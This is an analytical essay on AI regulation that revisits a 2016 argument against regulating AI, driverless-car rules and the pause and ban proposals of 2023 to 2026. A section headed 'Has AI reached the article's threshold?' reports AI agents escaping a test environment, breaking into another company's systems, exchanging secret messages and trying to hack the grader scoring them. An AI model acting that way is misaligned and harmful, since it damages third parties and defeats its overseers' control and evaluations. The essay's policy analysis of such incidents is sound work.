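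In 2016 the White House asked for public comments on AI, and many called for precautionary measures. The most restrictive proposals came from people worried about discrimination and inequality, so Thierer and colleagues were not mainly answering fears of extinction. A White House report that year also called for "equal opportunity by design", meaning that engineers should guard against discrimination from the start of a project. Thierer and colleagues feared that this could give regulators control over every stage of writing and testing code, and so delay systems that might have reduced inequality. This is Sunstein's objection again, and it has a good deal of force against precautions aimed at a harm that is neither catastrophic nor irreversible.

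Their model was American internet policy in the 1990s, which they credit with letting a new industry grow under light rules. Gurkaynak and colleagues instead argue that nobody has managed to set universal rules for the internet in almost 60 years, apart from rules on domain names, so it would be naïve to expect success with AI. (The internet's forerunner, ARPANET, was only 47 years old in 2016.) These two lessons don't fit together especially well, because if nobody could have regulated the internet, governments don't deserve credit for letting it grow.

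Waiting to deal with problems until they appear works only if it is still possible to deal with them then. Thierer and colleagues had some reason to assume it would be, because they expected most AI of the next few decades to remain narrow and highly specialised. That forecast turned out to be poor. By 2023 the public was using general-purpose models that could write essays, explain tax rules and fix faulty software. Thierer and colleagues had themselves urged policymakers to remember how badly people forecast AI.

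Licensing is precautionary because it applies before anyone has been hurt. A doctor, for example, must have a licence before treating a first patient. Haupt (2019), in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, proposed starting with the existing rules for professionals when AI gives medical or legal advice. While a licensed professional supervises the system, that person's licence may be enough for now. But if an unsupervised system supplies a skill that the people around it lack, Haupt thought the system itself should need a licence. She did not expect professional discipline to work on a machine, because the threat of punishment is unlikely to change its behaviour. She also found that even sceptics of AI regulation seemed willing to accept rules for particular sectors.

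### Driverless cars as a test case

The main lawyer Gurkaynak and colleagues argue against is John Frank Weaver, who wrote *We Need to Pass Legislation on Artificial Intelligence Early and Often* for *Slate* in 2014. Weaver praised California for requiring a test driver in each of Google's self-driving cars. Gurkaynak and colleagues present his praise as an example of the thinking that might lead regulators to block AGI. They also criticize him for supporting four states' restrictions on cars "that are not even on the market yet".

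They name the four as Mississippi, Florida, Nevada and California. (Mississippi is probably a slip for Michigan, which passed a law on automated vehicles in 2013.) In the next paragraph they describe Nevada as the first state to authorise self-driving cars, and they welcome laws that let the technology develop. Nevada's law could be both permissive and restrictive because it allowed the cars under certain conditions. Much early regulation works this way, and a company may prefer it to no law at all. The article reports that many countries needed an amendment to the Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty with 73 parties, before they could allow automated vehicles, so leaving the law alone would have kept the cars off their roads.

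It also matters little that the cars were not yet on sale, because Google was testing them on public roads, among people who had not agreed to take part. Scherer uses the lawyer Peter Huber's term "public risk" for such dangers, which are widespread and largely outside the control of the people who bear them.

California's test-driver rule lasted until April 2018, when the state began letting companies apply to test cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, received the first permit that October. Tennessee, whose law against local bans the article praises, did not get an early robotaxi service. Waymo announced its plans for Nashville only in September 2025, when California was already one of its main markets. This is weak evidence about the laws, since Waymo has its headquarters in California and had many reasons to start there, but it suggests that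 the test-driver rule did no lasting damage.

Arizona is a better comparison. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because the company would not apply for a testing permit. Uber took the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In March 2018 one of them killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe while the test driver was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, blamed the driver's inattention and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. The death is evidence against Arizona's light rules, but it also shows that a test driver is less of a safeguard than Weaver might have hoped.

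Waymo's cars now give hundreds of thousands of rides a week. According to the company's own analyses, they are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. If that is right, any rule that delayed the cars also led to injuries. These analyses are the best support the article's welfare argument has received, but they come from a company with an interest in the result. They also describe the cars after years of testing under rules like California's, so they can't show how safe the cars of 2014 would have been without a test driver.

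Such analyses are more informative about injuries than deaths, because fatal crashes are rare. In the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were safer than human drivers. American drivers were then killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. At a death rate of r per mile, the chance of covering n miles without a death is e^(−rn). At the human rate, this chance falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. A company therefore needs a large fleet and years of driving to learn from experience how often its cars kill people, and experience cannot establish the risk of a one-time catastrophe in time to prevent it.

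Waymo has issued several software recalls since 2024 to correct faults discovered when the cars were already on public roads. A regulator can also act before anyone is hurt. For instance, if the cars handled freeway roadworks badly, a state could bar them from freeways.

Such a restriction would be precautionary but narrow, because the cars could still carry passengers on city streets. Regulators can let the technology spread and correct it as they go because they can see what the cars are doing and the company can take them off the road at once. Weaver's opponents can fairly cite this as a reason to permit first and restrict later. But the argument applies to an AGI only if its developers could stop it just as easily, and the precautionary case is based on the fear that they could not.

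### Who has cited the article?

Some later writers cite the article for points that have little to do with its argument. An online encyclopedia entry on the regulation of AI cites it three times. One citation supports a sentence about the risk that regulation will prevent AGI, which represents the article fairly. The other two are in a sentence listing fields thought to need public strategies for managing and regulating AI, where the article is cited for robotics and autonomous vehicles. It does discuss both, but a reader who saw only that sentence would think it favoured regulation.

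Haupt does not cite "Stifling Artificial Intelligence." Her source for the view that AI should stay largely free of regulation is a newspaper column, Andrew Burt's *Leave A.I. Alone* (2018), although Gurkaynak and colleagues had argued for much the same thing in a law journal two years earlier. She cites Scherer in several of her 92 footnotes, as one of the writers who had proposed a plan for regulating AI.

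## How does the article compare with later proposals to pause or ban advanced AI?

In 2016 Gurkaynak and colleagues argued against restrictions that hardly anyone had proposed. The open letter they criticized called only for research. But in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the organisation behind that letter, the Future of Life Institute, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It proposed that the labs and outside experts use the time to write shared safety protocols, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs didn't stop quickly. None of the leading labs announced a pause.

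In October 2025 the institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely, and "strong public buy-in". Steve Wozniak signed it, as he had the letters of 2015 and 2023. The article's account of what the institute wanted was wrong in 2016 but fairly accurate by 2025.

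The main proposals of 2026 came from AI companies and from Congress. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, one of the DeepMind founders who had signed the 2015 letter. The employees think that companies may soon automate AI research and that progress may then outpace anyone's ability to control the results. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

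Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed that statement and went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. In the first step of his plan, each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety work. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

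Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place.

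| Proposal | What would stop | What triggers it | What ends it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The article, 2016 | Nothing yet | AI meeting the threshold ability test | Not stated | Not stated |
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Immediate | A date, at least six months later | The labs, or governments if the labs failed to act |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Immediate | Scientific consensus on safety and public support | Not stated |
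| Employees' statement, July 2026 | Nothing yet | A future need to buy time | Not stated | An international effort with US support |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Nothing completely; models would improve more slowly | Immediate | No date; he hopes to gain a year or two | Outside evaluators, then companies and governments |
| Sanders–Casar bill, the ban | Development and use of superintelligence | The bill becoming law | Nothing | A new federal agency, with prison sentences of up to 20 years |
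| Sanders–Casar bill, the pause | Development of advanced AI | The bill becoming law | The agency having rules and model reviews in place | The same agency |

Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill the same month, but private members' bills like his seldom become law without the government's help. Sanders has also proposed a moratorium on new data centres, which would limit the computing power available for AI rather than ban a type of model. By October 2026 no government had banned superintelligence.

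### Where the ban would begin

The *Statement on Superintelligence* concerns systems that could greatly outperform all humans at almost every mental task, which is close to what the article calls ASI. Sanders and Casar set a much lower threshold for superintelligence. In their summary, a system is superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. Under the article's definitions, a machine that matched humans would be AGI, and only if it could do every intellectual task. The bill would therefore permanently forbid AGI, which Gurkaynak and colleagues wanted governments to promote and feared regulators might try to block.

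The ban might even cover models that are already on sale. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, argued at a *New York Times* conference in November 2026 that today's models already count as AGI (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). If so, the new agency would have to start with existing products, since its duties would include supervising the destruction of superintelligence. The sponsors may not intend this, since the press release says the banned systems "surpass human intelligence". The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That is closer to the danger the sponsors describe, but a regulator would have to test for this ability without letting a system attempt it.

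The article's demand for a robust definition of AI is more convincing here than it was against laws based on computing power. If a law only requires developers to file reports, a rough definition that covers the wrong model does little harm, but a developer who faces 20 years in prison needs to know in advance which models are illegal.

On 29 September, President Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage and asked Congress to write the new term into law, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). This adds to the confusion because, if he and Sanders both succeeded, American law would use almost the same word for all AI and for the kind it prohibited.

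Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, avoids part of this problem. On the same panel as Hodak, he proposed an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models. His proposal would leave most ANI alone, as the article wanted, and regulators could measure the size of a training run without comparing a machine with a human mind. He said that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years and "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. The article doesn't consider that opponents of regulation may end up with harsher rules by resisting modest ones.

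### When is a slowdown premature?

Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from them. He compares the idea to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Gurkaynak and colleagues made much the same objection to regulation in 2016, arguing that nobody could yet identify AI's real disadvantages. But Amodei thinks researchers can now learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, and that another year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

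He asked what anyone would have done with the extra time in 2023. The signatories of that year's letter proposed using it to write safety protocols and design better oversight. Some of that work didn't require a dangerous model to study. Six months would probably have been too short to finish it, but in July 2026 Amodei and his fellow signatories were still writing that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow AI down. Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, said that people must build such tools "before we need them". The article's example of bacteria filling a bottle supports his point.

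Amodei's view changed quickly. In January 2026 he thought a slowdown was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on, according to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026). By June his company thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". But he proposed legislation with audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits that would prevent AI from taking over the whole job of improving itself. A strict enough speed limit would amount to a pause, so the difference between his position and Hendrycks's depends heavily on where legislators set the limit.

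Both sides want research into safe goals. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted labs to focus more on making existing systems safer and easier to understand. Amodei would use the time gained for alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Gurkaynak and colleagues recommended the same kind of research, but they also wanted governments to promote AGI research in general, which assumes that safety work can keep up. Amodei writes that he lost confidence in this assumption only in the months before his September essay.

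### Has AI reached the article's threshold?

In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents at OpenAI had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sanders's office says there were over 1,000 agents. They got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Amodei says they also attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged incidents of their own, which Amodei considers less severe.

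The attack on the grader resembles the article's story of an AGI that protects a pine plantation by wiping out the local insects. In both cases, a system pursues its goal in a way its developers would never have accepted. Gurkaynak and colleagues deserve some credit for describing this kind of accident ten years earlier.

Nobody was hurt in the real breach, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally badly aligned group of agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is the forecast of one executive who has an interest in people believing that AI is powerful, though the breach itself did happen.

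The benefits were also substantial by late 2026. Waymo's figures suggest that its driverless cars have prevented many injuries. Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code by June, according to Semafor. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, credited AI with breakthroughs in mathematics and faster scientific research. Hugging Face used AI to fight off the agents. The largest benefits are still only hoped for. Amodei, for example, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

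The threshold ability test weighs harms that AI could do against benefits it has already shown, so cures that AI has yet to find don't count. By this test, AI has probably reached the threshold, because agents have already broken into another company's systems and a larger attack of the same kind might outweigh the benefits so far. AI also meets the article's other benchmark, being "a competitor with the human mind", at least in programming and mathematics. It would not meet a stricter threshold that required it to have already done more harm than good.

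Reaching the threshold does not justify every restriction. The breach is direct evidence for rules about containing agents during tests and reporting escapes promptly. The article accepts essential standards, and these rules would now qualify because they address a harm that has already occurred. The breach gives much weaker support to a permanent ban on every system that matches human ability, and the article's argument about extinction also applies best to such a ban.

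### The objections of 2026

The article's argument about lost welfare still comes up. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (August 2025), John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked Amodei whether the big risk was that people would regulate badly or slow progress and so miss out on a great deal of human welfare. Amodei replied that members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later.

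Collison mentioned Amodei's suggestion that AI might produce economic growth of 10% a year, which allows a rough estimate of the cost of delay. Suppose AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, and a pause postpones the change by one year. Output will then be about 7% lower than it would have been without the pause (1.02/1.10 ≈ 0.93), for as long as growth stays at 10%. After a two-year delay it will be about 14% lower. The economy will still reach any given size, but nine or ten months later for each year of delay. This is a very large cost, larger than any the article showed, though Amodei's slowdown would cost less than a complete halt.

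Trump objects to international control. In February 2026 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke in India about rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). On 29 September Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI, using the same verb as the article's title. That day six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-page White House accord that provides for outside evaluators but largely lets the companies police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start", as Basu reported. Days later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

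Trump has been less absolute in practice. In May he said that he and President Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", as Salvador (2026) noted in *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support*, an admiring piece on the website of a pro-Trump policy group. In November Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. Gurkaynak and colleagues anticipated part of Trump's position when they argued that nobody had managed to set universal rules for the internet. But they doubted such rules could work, while Trump's government opposes them on principle.

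Hodak's main objection to a ban on AI training was that enforcing it would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". This objection is largely new. The article comes closest to it in a warning, taken from Lessig, about regulation through software code. Scherer came closer in 2016 by pointing out that people could do AI research discreetly. For now Hodak probably exaggerates, because inspectors could watch the few data centres large enough to train a frontier model without watching everyone else. But his objection gets stronger over time. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, it will fall about a thousandfold in ten years, and inspectors who began with sites of 100,000 chips will have to watch sites of about 100. A short pause would avoid most of this problem, unlike a permanent ban.

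Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for an end to open-source AI and for concentrating power in Anthropic. The article had made a similar complaint about the 2015 letter, asking who "we" were to decide what is good for humanity. Palihapitiya's complaint is stronger, because Anthropic would help set limits that also bound its competitors.

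Getting rivals to comply may be the hardest problem, and none of the article's premises concerns it. Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else, in a passage Downes (2026) quotes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his commentary on Amodei's essay. Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all promised to stop or pause if their safeguards fall behind, and says none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. This criticism is a little harsh on OpenAI, which said in August that it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns.

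If each company would prefer a joint slowdown and races only because it expects the others to race, evaluators who can confirm that everyone has slowed may be enough. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest that many people inside the companies would prefer a joint slowdown. If a company would rather race ahead while its rivals hold back, evaluators can expose it, but someone else has to stop it. Sanders and Casar would use prison sentences. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, has called for a law that lets the government block the most advanced models if they prove unsafe.

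No such authority exists between states. One expert thinks that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against the development of superintelligence abroad. Until other countries agreed, the ban would apply to American developers but not Chinese ones, though export controls could limit the chips Chinese developers could buy.
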